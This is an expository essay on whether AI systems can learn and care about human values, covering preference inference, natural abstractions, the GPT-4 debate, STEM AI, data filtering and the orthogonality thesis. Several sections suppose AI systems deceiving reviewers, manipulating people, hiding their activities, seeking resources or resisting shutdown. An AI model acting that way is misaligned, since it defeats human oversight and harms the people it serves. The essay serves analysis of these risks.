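This ignorance can lead the machine to choose badly. Regret is the amount by which a policy's reward falls short of the best possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, some reward function would give it at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose the machine has to decide whether Maya sleeps or gets up. If it lets her sleep when sleeping is worth −1 and getting up is worth 1, its regret is 2, the largest possible. Tossing a coin would reduce its worst-case regret to an average of 1, which is the lowest it can achieve.

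### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rescue the machine. They measure simplicity by program length, as Solomonoff's prior does.

Suppose the shortest description of everything Maya would ever do is a billion bits long. A planner and reward function that explain her behaviour can't have a much shorter combined description, because applying the planner to the reward function gives her behaviour. The three explanations in the table are hardly any longer, each needing perhaps an extra hundred bits or so. The first needs only the policy, an instruction to reward whatever the policy does, and a planner that picks the highest reward. The second adds two minus signs, and the third adds an instruction to ignore the reward.

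The friends' explanation needs much more detail, such as how much weight Maya gives to comfort, whether that depends on the weather, and whether running is her own wish or her doctor's. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include this bias and also explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

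They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about whether a choice was rational after hearing an argument. A reasonable explanation of Maya's behaviour therefore contains information about whoever is judging her that her behaviour doesn't supply. If this information makes the explanation 10,000 bits longer than those in the table, a simplicity prior favours each of them over it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

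Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the three odd explanations are nearly as short as any explanation can be. They only conjecture that the reasonable explanation is longer. If Maya's brain really does contain something like goals and something like a planner, describing them might be the shortest way to describe her behaviour. The reasonable explanation could then be a hundred bits shorter than its rivals, which is a huge advantage under this prior. But a hundred bits is a small enough difference that using another programming language could reverse the order.

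Reversing the friends' explanation causes a similar problem. If Maya's wants and her planner are both reversed, her behaviour stays the same and the length of the description changes by only a few bits. A ten-bit difference would still favour the shorter version by about 1,000 to 1, but which version is shorter may depend on the language used to describe them.

Other measures of simplicity don't clearly help. Measuring simplicity by running time leaves the third explanation just as attractive, because a planner that ignores rewards runs fast. Limiting the complexity of the reward function also favours the third explanation, since its reward is always zero, while limiting the complexity of the planner favours the other two. One could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other absurd explanations would meet this condition.

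### Assumptions that would help

People infer each other's wants every day and often agree, although the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone can't supply these beliefs.

A few modest assumptions would greatly help a machine explain Maya's behaviour. The second explanation becomes very unlikely if people seldom do the opposite of what they want, and the third becomes very unlikely if people's wants explain at least some of their choices. The first is harder to rule out because some people do like to sleep in. A machine could assume that someone who calmly and repeatedly regrets a choice has probably made a mistake. This assumption favours the friends' explanation, but it will sometimes be wrong, as when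 a person feels guilty about something harmless.

Armstrong later worked on a more detailed plan. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, it starts from partial preferences, which are simple judgements that one thing is better than another, along with the situation the person was picturing. Maya might prefer running to sleeping when she pictures the next day, but change her mind when she pictures the cold street. She might also prefer to act on her evening judgements, which is a preference about her preferences. The plan sorts preferences by level, combines them starting from the highest, and produces a single ranking of possible histories of the world. Someone has to choose the rules for combining them, and those rules are normative assumptions too.

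Another possibility is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be relying on his confidence.

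If Alice were a program, someone reading the code could see whether it estimated its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when those chances were high or low. But this works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain don't have names. So brain scans may provide more evidence about people's values, but somebody still has to interpret the scans.

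The theorem assumes that the machine knows people's whole policy, so the machine could predict them perfectly and still lack evidence about what they want. This lack of evidence can do harm in ordinary cases. If an advertising system uses a manipulative advert to get Maya to buy a watch and assumes that she chooses rationally, it will conclude that she wanted the watch.

### What people write about their values

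Most of what people reveal about their values is in language, including diaries, court judgments, advice columns and long arguments about whether someone behaved badly. But text alone doesn't get around the theorem, because Maya's statements are also part of her behaviour and a machine can explain them in the same odd ways. Under the first explanation in the table, for example, she could write "I wish I had got up" because she enjoys writing that sentence.

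Text contains many normative assumptions. Readers of enough novels and advice columns will learn that people often want two things at once, that tiredness weakens resolve, and that a promise made at gunpoint doesn't reveal what someone wants. A machine that had learned this would produce the friends' explanation of Maya's mornings almost immediately. Text can therefore supply missing knowledge and concepts, and show which explanations people find plausible.

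People lie, flatter, write fiction and defend views they don't hold, so a machine that infers human values from text has to judge how far to trust what it reads. It can't learn this from text alone. A developer could tell it to assume that people are usually sincere when they calmly state their own wishes, which is a form of the principle of charity. If the machine found the same advice in a book, it would still need a reason to trust the book.

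Disagreement between writers is a further problem. A library contains arguments for and against putting family before strangers. A machine can count the writers on each side, but to get an answer from that count it needs another assumption, such as that the majority is right or that people with more experience of the matter should be given more weight. Text also leaves out what people don't know about themselves. For example, few people could have written down how much an irrelevant number affects the price they will pay for chocolate.

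### Natural abstractions

Human values might be easier for a machine to learn if it divided up the world as people do. The AI researcher John Wentworth thinks a machine probably would divide it up that way. *Natural Abstractions*, by Jenner, Lang and Chan, summarises his natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. An abstraction here, such as "tree" or "temperature", is a summary that leaves out most of the detail.

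Wentworth, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, starts with physical examples. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, and nobody outside it can keep track of them all. Almost everything about the gas that affects distant objects depends on a few quantities, such as its pressure, volume and temperature, which a short law connects. One can write this idea as

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

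- X is the full detail of one part of the world, such as the position and speed of every molecule.
- Y is anything far away from it.
- f(X) is the summary.
- P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given the full detail, and P(Y | f(X)) is its probability given only the summary.

If the two probabilities are equal, a distant observer loses nothing by forgetting the details. In one of Wentworth's numerical examples, the strongest statistical link between distant parts is about 5,000 times as strong as the second strongest, and the rest are far weaker. One or two numbers therefore carry nearly all the information that reaches a distant observer. An alien physicist who observed the gas from outside should find the same summary useful. This argument would also explain why nobody thinks in fridgeons, because whether a distant fridge is on makes no difference to what a particle does.

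The main objection is that most of the evidence for convergence comes from systems with similar inputs. Today's AI systems learn from photographs, text and code that people produced, at the scale of things people notice. Two systems that develop similar concepts may therefore have copied human ones instead of discovering concepts that any observer would need. A better test would compare systems trained on very different data, for example by including one trained only on ocean sensor measurements. Jenner and colleagues also criticise the theory's progress and its relevance to AI safety, although they formally prove several of its results.

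Human values may be a hard case even if the hypothesis is true. Wentworth has been more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values are. A distant observer has good reason to keep track of trees, children and friendships because they affect many other things, but exactly how people balance honesty and kindness may affect very little that such an observer could notice. Several natural concepts are also close to human values, such as what people praise, what they pay for and what makes them smile. A machine could learn all of these and still mistake one of them for what people would endorse on reflection.

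### Measuring a model's knowledge of moral judgements

One way to test how much a language model has learned about values is to have it predict people's moral judgements. A single accuracy figure can hide consistent errors about a minority. Suppose a population has two groups, the larger with 90% of the people, and the groups agree on 80 of 100 moral questions. If everyone within a group agrees and the model always gives the larger group's answer, it is right 98% of the time for a randomly chosen person and question. For members of the smaller group, it is right only 80% of the time, and it is wrong on all 20 questions where the groups disagree.

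Questions that everyone finds easy can raise the score in a similar way. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to kick a dog for fun, so a high score on a test full of such questions is little evidence that a model understands harder ones. Disagreement also limits the score. If 75% of people approve of an act and 25% don't, a model that gives one answer for everybody can match at most 75% of people. To do better, it would have to learn who holds which view. Alternatively, it could predict the percentage of people who approve.

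New cases test understanding better than familiar dilemmas, because a model may have learned the answers to familiar ones from published opinions. An examiner could write pairs of questions that people find equally difficult, one familiar and one about a technology or custom the model has never encountered. The examiner could then measure how much more accuracy drops on the unfamiliar questions for the model than for people predicting each other's answers. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can predict people's judgments, which may be wrong.

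### The argument over GPT-4

Matthew Barnett claimed in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had already made it much easier to specify a function that scores how good any outcome is, with roughly the judgement of an ordinary person. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, had often described this AI safety problem as difficult.

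One of Barnett's examples was Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). In the story, a man wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. The son also wanted her to be alive and unhurt, and wanted many other things he would never have thought to list. Barnett also cited a 2017 talk in which Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron.

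Barnett thought GPT-4 behaved very differently. It seemed to him that it usually did what people meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and that it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person. This was his impression rather than a measurement, although he offered to bet on future models.

Barnett distinguished understanding human values from conveying that understanding to people, since a machine might understand them and keep its conclusions to itself or lie about them. He argued that GPT-4 did both, because people could ask it about an outcome and get a usable answer. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, that making an AI care was easy, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

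Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting which outcomes people would approve of. In his view, complexity matters because developers have to get something complicated into the machine's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared GPT-4's progress to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had explicitly rejected the claim Yudkowsky was attacking.

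Another commenter restated the dispute in terms of how many bits it takes to specify human values. In this summary, Yudkowsky thinks human values are a small target that needs a long description, while Barnett thinks the description is now short because a programmer can write "ask GPT what is good". Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. Bensinger objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. A defender of Barnett replied that a person on the phone would be slow and would know little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge.

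The difficulty with simplicity also applies to short descriptions because, as one commenter pointed out, a machine with a better model of the world can describe every goal more briefly, including the bad ones. A better model helps single out the right goal only if it shortens that goal's description relative to its rivals'. A machine that knows a lot about people can describe both "what people would endorse" and "what people will click on" in a few bits.

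Soares denied ever thinking it was hard to get an AI to understand values. He pointed to the abstract of his paper on value learning, which warns that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act as intended. He also thought GPT-4's answers were not in the right form to guide a superintelligent machine.

A model of human values that gives adequate advice might still be a poor target for optimisation. Suppose it badly overrates one plan in a million. Someone who asks it about a few dozen ordinary plans will probably never see such an error. A machine that searches a billion plans for the highest score will encounter about a thousand overrated plans, and may well choose one of them. Human judgement would have the same weakness under such a search. Barnett thought it unreasonable to require better than human judgement, and argued that MIRI's own examples had not required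 it.

Bensinger similarly said that the cauldron story illustrated how hard it is to define a goal that is safe to pursue to the limit, even for a small task, rather than a machine's failure to understand the word "fill". He thought better language skills were a reason for optimism only if someone could explain how to use them to control a superintelligence. One commenter suggested making AI systems reason in ordinary language so that people can read their thoughts. Bensinger agreed that MIRI had explored similar ideas but doubted that they solved a major part of the problem.

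Barnett has the stronger case about what changed in practice. Developers can now specify a goal in ordinary language and have a model fill in many unstated conditions, such as keeping the mother unhurt. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to use language this well so early. But the historical dispute is partly about what MIRI meant by specifying values. GPT-4 was real progress if MIRI meant producing a function that gives sensible answers to ordinary questions. Producing one that stays accurate under an extremely powerful search is much harder.

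Barnett asked Soares to name something in this area that people could do but models still couldn't by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to produce anything like Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that a machine should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. Soares admitted that this was only an indirect test. People arrive at such proposals after noticing how hard it is to directly name what is worth wanting, and he wanted to see whether a model would identify that difficulty without having read about it.

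## Whether a capable system can stay ignorant of people

Most research on AI and human values aims to give machines a better understanding of people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued that researchers should also try to build capable systems that understand people as little as possible. They used "human model" to mean a system's internal picture of how people think, behave or judge, such as a learned model of which outcomes people approve of.

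### Reasons for keeping people out

Suppose a city wants an AI system to design its public transport. Engineers first try the system on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with persuasive figures. Kumar and Garrabrant argued that these results are better evidence that the designs work if the system knows about transport but not about people. A system with a good model of its reviewers may instead have found designs that they like but that don't work, and they can't easily tell the difference.

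Suppose half of the system's designs are good, and reviewers approve all of those and 5% of the bad ones. About 95% of approved designs are then good. If the system knows its reviewers well enough to get 60% of its bad designs approved, that share drops to about 63%.

Ignorance of people doesn't fully remove the problem. Engineers who rework the system after every rejection may end up with a bad design that happens to fool the reviewers. If each bad design has a 5% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is about 64%. Kumar and Garrabrant recognised this but thought a system that models its own reviewers would be under much stronger pressure to fool them.

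They also worried that a programming error could reverse a system's goal. A puzzle-solving system might then avoid solving puzzles, but a system with an accurate picture of what people want might pursue what they most dread. A good model of human psychology would also help a system manipulate people or hide its activities from them. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

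Garrabrant later put more weight on monitoring. He thought people might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he thought it would be much harder to tell whether the system is modelling people to help or to manipulate them. If he is right, a ban on all thinking about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation alone.

### STEM AI and its critics

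Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) assesses a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it thought about nothing else. Such a system could still be very valuable, for example by helping to cure major diseases. But Hubinger points out that it could keep to its permitted subjects and still create another model that didn't.

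A STEM AI also couldn't help make later AI systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people, but its inventions might make powerful AI easier to build. Hubinger suggested using it to develop technologies that could help indirectly, such as emulating a whole brain on a computer, but wasn't sure this would work.

Kumar and Garrabrant had already admitted that it was unclear how to put such a system to good use. Someone with a superhuman theorem prover still has to work out how to use it to make the future better. People also leave a lot unsaid when they describe a task, and to fill in the gaps correctly, a machine needs some idea of what they want.

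Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, took this objection further. Each bit of information about what people want can halve the range of behaviours a system might adopt. Shah thinks the most useful systems will be those that get the most bits and interpret them correctly, which requires understanding people well. Systems without models of people would therefore matter only if nobody built the more useful kind first. That would take very strong global coordination or a single developer with an enormous lead. That developer would then have to change the course of the world with a system that couldn't consider how society would react.

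Garrabrant thought the approach deserved attention because no other plan satisfied him either, though he didn't claim it would probably succeed. Shah agreed that some advanced science is possible without models of humans, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But he expected more from improving systems that learn from people.

Developers have mostly built systems that learn from people. Today's leading language models learn from human writing and often from people's ratings of their answers. Data filtering, which removes unwanted material before training, is a narrower way to keep a system ignorant. Most leading developers do some filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026).

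### Traces in the task

Even a system that had never read about people could learn a good deal about them from the transport problem. The width of the seats is a clue to the size of passengers' bodies. Peaks in demand at eight in the morning and six in the evening suggest that passengers spend the day in one place and the night in another.

Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that it is hard even to specify this task without modelling people, since people will use the result. They added that abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. Ordinary surroundings also contain information about people. For example, a path worn across a lawn shows where people like to walk. Kumar and Garrabrant cited work by Shah and colleagues on using the information the world contains about people's preferences.

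A trace of people in a domain has no effect on a system that can't use it. AlphaZero mastered Go on a board whose size people chose, and presumably learned nothing about those people, because the rules of Go are complete without any facts about the players. A system can be superhuman and stay ignorant of people if its domain is closed in this way. Transport network design isn't closed, because facts about people improve the design.

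### Piecing together scattered hints

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models could work out a fact that their training data never stated. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between these cities and others given by their real names, using 5,045 examples for each code-named city. The other cities were all at least 2,000 km from the code-named one, and the distances contained small random errors.

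One distance puts a city somewhere on a circle around a known place. A second usually narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third can decide between them. Identifying a city therefore required combining several examples. The researchers then asked the model to name each hidden city without showing it any of the distances or letting it write out its reasoning. Across ten training runs, it gave the right name 56% of the time. A model that had learned the five names, but not which belonged to which code, would have scored 20%.

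The models could also use what they had inferred. On questions about local food, where the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, although the new training examples never mentioned food.

But GPT-3.5's earlier training had already covered Paris in detail. The experiment's training only had to connect a code name to a familiar city, and picking one city out of a thousand takes about ten bits. A system with no earlier training on Paris could have worked out the city's position but not what people eat there. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can recover a missing connection in a domain it has otherwise learned, but much weaker evidence that it could recover a whole missing domain.

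The training set was also unusually helpful because it consisted of relevant hints, which in ordinary training data would be scattered among irrelevant documents. The researchers thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would make this dangerous, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both.

Researchers have since found that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites an experiment in which training a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds made it generally act as if it came from the nineteenth century. Here too, the model presumably already knew about the period, and training on a few bird names was enough to make it use that knowledge.

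### Withholding a whole subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge of a specialised and potentially dangerous area of biology out of language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model got unfiltered data. For others, they removed documents that seemed related to the subject, and the strictest filter removed roughly 9% of all documents.

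The filtered models scored close to chance on one test of the withheld subject, in which a model judges each possible answer without seeing the others. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. They also stayed largely ignorant of the withheld subject after further training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, much more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

Briefing the models worked much faster. The team had another AI system write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of research papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well. They could still read and reason about biology, so they mostly lacked facts. However, the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary, so the result doesn't show that the models could have solved a hard problem in the subject after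 the same briefing.

Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data of smaller models by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, while trying to keep related subjects such as biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest size, a filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered model also scored close to chance on medical exam questions. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, which seems to suggest that better models are easier to keep ignorant.

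Small leaks into the training data can still matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in English documents, much as a modern footnote could reveal later events to a model trained on old books.

In a later study, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) found that better models also need less data to recover what they missed. They trained some chess models only on games without a check, an attack on the king that the player must answer immediately, and then showed them the first check in a new game. In 65% to 68% of cases, the legal reply these models ranked highest was the one the player had made, compared with 68% to 71% for normally trained models. The models had learned almost everything about which reply to prefer from games without checks.

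The training hadn't fully taught the models that they must respond to a check. In a related experiment, a model was trained on chess games that contained checks, but not on how to answer them. It assigned about half of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training to models like this one, the most advanced versions reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting a warm-up period before the restored training.

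The more a model had learned about the rest of chess, the less data it needed to learn to answer checks. This saving was largely specific to real chess. The same partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an arbitrary rule that was as hard as the real one for a new model. So as a model improves, it falls further behind an unfiltered model in the withheld subject, but it needs less data to catch up.

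Knowledge of people would be much harder to filter out of training data than knowledge of medicine or a rule of chess. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as using toxic language. Almost everything people write contains clues to how they behave. A filter that removed all these clues might leave little besides equations and measurements. A system trained on what remained would probably take longer to learn about people, because it would know fewer related subjects, but it would also be less useful.

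### Existence, behaviour and values

A system needs very little information to learn that someone else exists. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one against anyone having chosen the numbers in its engineering problems. It then sees eight measurements in a row that end in zero. If somebody rounded them, every one was certain to end in zero. Otherwise, each had a one in ten chance. The likelihood ratio is 10⁸, so the odds are now 100 to 1 that somebody chose the numbers. The system has to think of this possibility first, though, and it still knows almost nothing about who chose them.

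Predicting what people do takes more information, and how much depends on the prediction. A week of hourly passenger counts is only 168 numbers, and may be enough to forecast next week's demand on a bus route. Those counts don't help a system predict whether an official will believe a lie. It would need many observations of people in different situations, or access to what they have written.

Shah thought a very capable system with goals of its own might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could then learn about people quickly and turn against them. He therefore thought STEM AI might be less risky than the alternatives for systems somewhat smarter than people, but he was much more afraid of it at higher levels of ability. Cutting off the system's access to information about the outside world would slow this learning,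 but would also rule out most practical work.

Knowing what people value is harder still because, as with Maya and her alarm clock, many different wants could explain the same behaviour. The transport system could predict from passenger counts that people will crowd onto a new fast line, but it couldn't tell whether they enjoy the speed or resent having to live so far from work. It may never need to find out, since demand would be the same either way.

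Ignorance of what people value is therefore likely to last longest. But the safety case for leaving out human models depends mainly on a system being unable to predict and fool people, and it could learn to do both much sooner. For a while, a system might know enough about people to deceive them but not enough to recognise what would harm them. Kumar and Garrabrant did not discuss this stage, but they thought a developer should decide early whether to model people at all, because anyone who models them needs to do it very well.

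## Knowing human values without caring about them

A system that understands people well may still have no wish to help them. The argument over how likely this is goes back to a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what was learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reward them and unhappiness would discourage them.

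Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it requires a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a tiny smiley from a human face, a distinction even simple neural networks could learn.

### Telling things apart and sorting them

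In an email replying to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell a human smile from a tiny molecular smiley face. Any computer can do that by comparing pictures of them pixel by pixel. But sorting pictures into smiles and everything else requires a rule, and the pictures don't contain one.

Suppose the training photos of smiling people are labeled plus, and those of frowns, cats and boats are labeled minus. One rule accepts only smiling people, and another also accepts smiley faces. Both sort the training photos perfectly. *Magical Categories*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, points out how many such rules there are. A black-and-white picture of two by two pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort these into two groups. Labeling ten of them still leaves 64 ways to sort the other six. For pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, there are 2 to the power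 of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ ways to sort all the possible forms.

Greater intelligence doesn't make up for missing evidence. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an anecdote, which may not be true, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. All the photos with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise clouds. He thinks even a planet-sized network would have done the same with those photos.

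Hibbard could answer that a superintelligence would have much more evidence than labelled photos, because it could read his papers and ask him what he meant. That seems right. But if engineers have hard-wired the recogniser, understanding Hibbard better doesn't change what the machine is rewarded for. By 2006 Hibbard had given up hard-wiring and wanted the machine to keep learning what happiness is, partly from people's expressions of agreement. Yudkowsky thought the machine could mass-produce those expressions too.

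A machine rewarded for making people smile might be unsafe even if it recognised smiles perfectly. *Magical Categories* argues that a weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work well, while a powerful one could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The powerful machine would still be identifying smiles correctly, but its designers rewarded smiles when they wanted happiness.

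### Loosemore's checking code

Loosemore sides with Hibbard in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He discusses a machine programmed to make people happy that decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. He thinks developers could easily prevent this by adding code that stops the machine whenever its plan conflicts with what they say they meant.

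Yudkowsky called it an extremely good idea to have a machine check its plans with its programmers, but he feared that the machine might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check its plans with the programmers would rewire their brains before checking whether they minded.

Loosemore's main argument is that the machine's behavior would be inconsistent with what it knows. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong and that many of its concepts are vague. The programmers' protests about the dopamine drip would be strong evidence of a mistake. If the machine carried on anyway, it would be acting as if it were infallible while knowing that it wasn't. Loosemore adds that such a machine would have made similar blunders throughout its development, and so could hardly have become superintelligent.

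But knowing that you make mistakes is mainly a reason to check your beliefs. The machine might check whether the drip produces "happiness" as its code defines the word, and find that it does. A commenter on Loosemore's essay imagined a machine that maximises benevolence as defined by a piece of code called B001 and then discovers that its makers would have preferred B002. The commenter asked why a machine that maximises B001 would switch. Loosemore replied that this merely repeated the scenario he had shown to be incoherent.

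The commenter's argument is stronger. A machine that ignored evidence about the world would stay stupid, but a machine could ignore its makers' wishes and still learn physics. Loosemore's argument works for a machine whose goal is to do what its programmers intended, because their protests would be evidence that it was failing at that goal.

### Understanding that comes too late

Rob Bensinger replied to Loosemore in 2013 that a machine may know exactly what people meant and not care. He argued that programmers have to give the machine a goal while it is still too simple to understand an instruction such as "be good to people", so they use whatever rough criteria they can put into code. The machine may later understand what they had in mind and even predict that they will regret what they wrote, but its decisions will still follow from the code.

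The programmers can't ask the finished machine how they should have built the first version. They also can't tell the first version to adopt better values once it is clever enough, because they would have to define "better" in code that the first version can use. If their definition is slightly wrong, the machine will use its later intelligence to pursue the wrong thing.

Bensinger also accepted that if programmers could make a machine care about their true intentions, they would have solved the problem. Loosemore's checking code is an attempt to do this. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how hard the code would be to write. Loosemore thinks it would be ordinary engineering, while Bensinger thinks it could be as hard as writing down human values directly.

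Language models have changed the order of events that Bensinger described. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* points out that these models learn at a fairly predictable pace, so developers can pause training when a model understands something of human values but is not yet dangerous. The developers can then use that understanding to set the model's goals. For example, a limited number of human ratings can change a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, because the model already has the concepts behind the ratings.

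The essay also describes a plan for a different kind of system, with a separate part for judging how good things are. Developers would get the system to think about human flourishing, record which parts of its network become active, and adjust the judging part to value that activity. They would have to choose the right concept, and the essay leaves open whether the system would keep valuing it after further learning. The same gap between a model that can say what is good and a machine that pursues it remained in Barnett's dispute with MIRI over GPT-4.

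### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis generalises Bensinger's point. It concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. He argues that an agent could have a great deal of this skill and have no final goal except counting grains of sand.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely or that giving a machine any particular goal would be easy.

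Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to illustrate that an agent can be intelligent without being fully reasonable. A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for pain on a future Tuesday, which doesn't matter to him at all. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man may still be an excellent planner, able to arrange for his operation to fall on a Tuesday.

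David Hume held that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still have no motive to act on any of them. Bostrom says his orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have stronger desires, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

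### A machine that plays Go

Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for AI risk depends on two meanings of "intelligence". They reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity's existence.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, like a person's but greater. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

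To show why one meaning can't serve for both, Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent descendant of AlphaGo that wants only to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect such a machine to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, and to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off. Yet they apparently don't expect it to realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They argue that a machine that can see that banks and power supplies are relevant should also be able to see that it might question its goal.

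They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general, despite her much wider view, never questions her final goal of winning the war. The Go machine could likewise consider banks, governments and power stations only for their effect on its chances of winning.

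Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a thought can be "accessible" in two ways. In the weak sense, a machine can consider whether a claim is true, and in the strong sense, it can also come to accept the claim. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, including whether promises matter. But more intelligence may make it less likely to accept a claim that is false, as it does with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

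Häggström then argues that the claim about promises is false for the Go machine, because the machine uses "better" to mean winning more games. This is the weakest step in his reply. The machine is supposed to be superintelligent, so it knows that people don't use "better" that way. It could accept that breaking a promise is worse in the sense people intend and still break its promises. The argument needs only this much, since Häggström himself expects that a machine told that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments would agree and ask why that should stop it.

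### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström's stronger argument is about how an agent decides whether to change its goal. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might consider protecting ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the number of paperclips it expects to result, because that is the only standard it has. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will not switch.

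In exceptional cases, an agent can serve its final goal by changing it. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip machine. The captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the captive changes its goal, and will destroy the captive and every paperclip it can find if the captive refuses. The captive changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Bostrom gives milder examples, such as an agent that adopts honesty as a final goal so that others will trade with it.

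The argument also assumes that the machine has a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligence couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and switch goals. Häggström answered that the final goal of a machine that switched would always have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because the two sides disagree partly about whether a machine can have such a stable goal.

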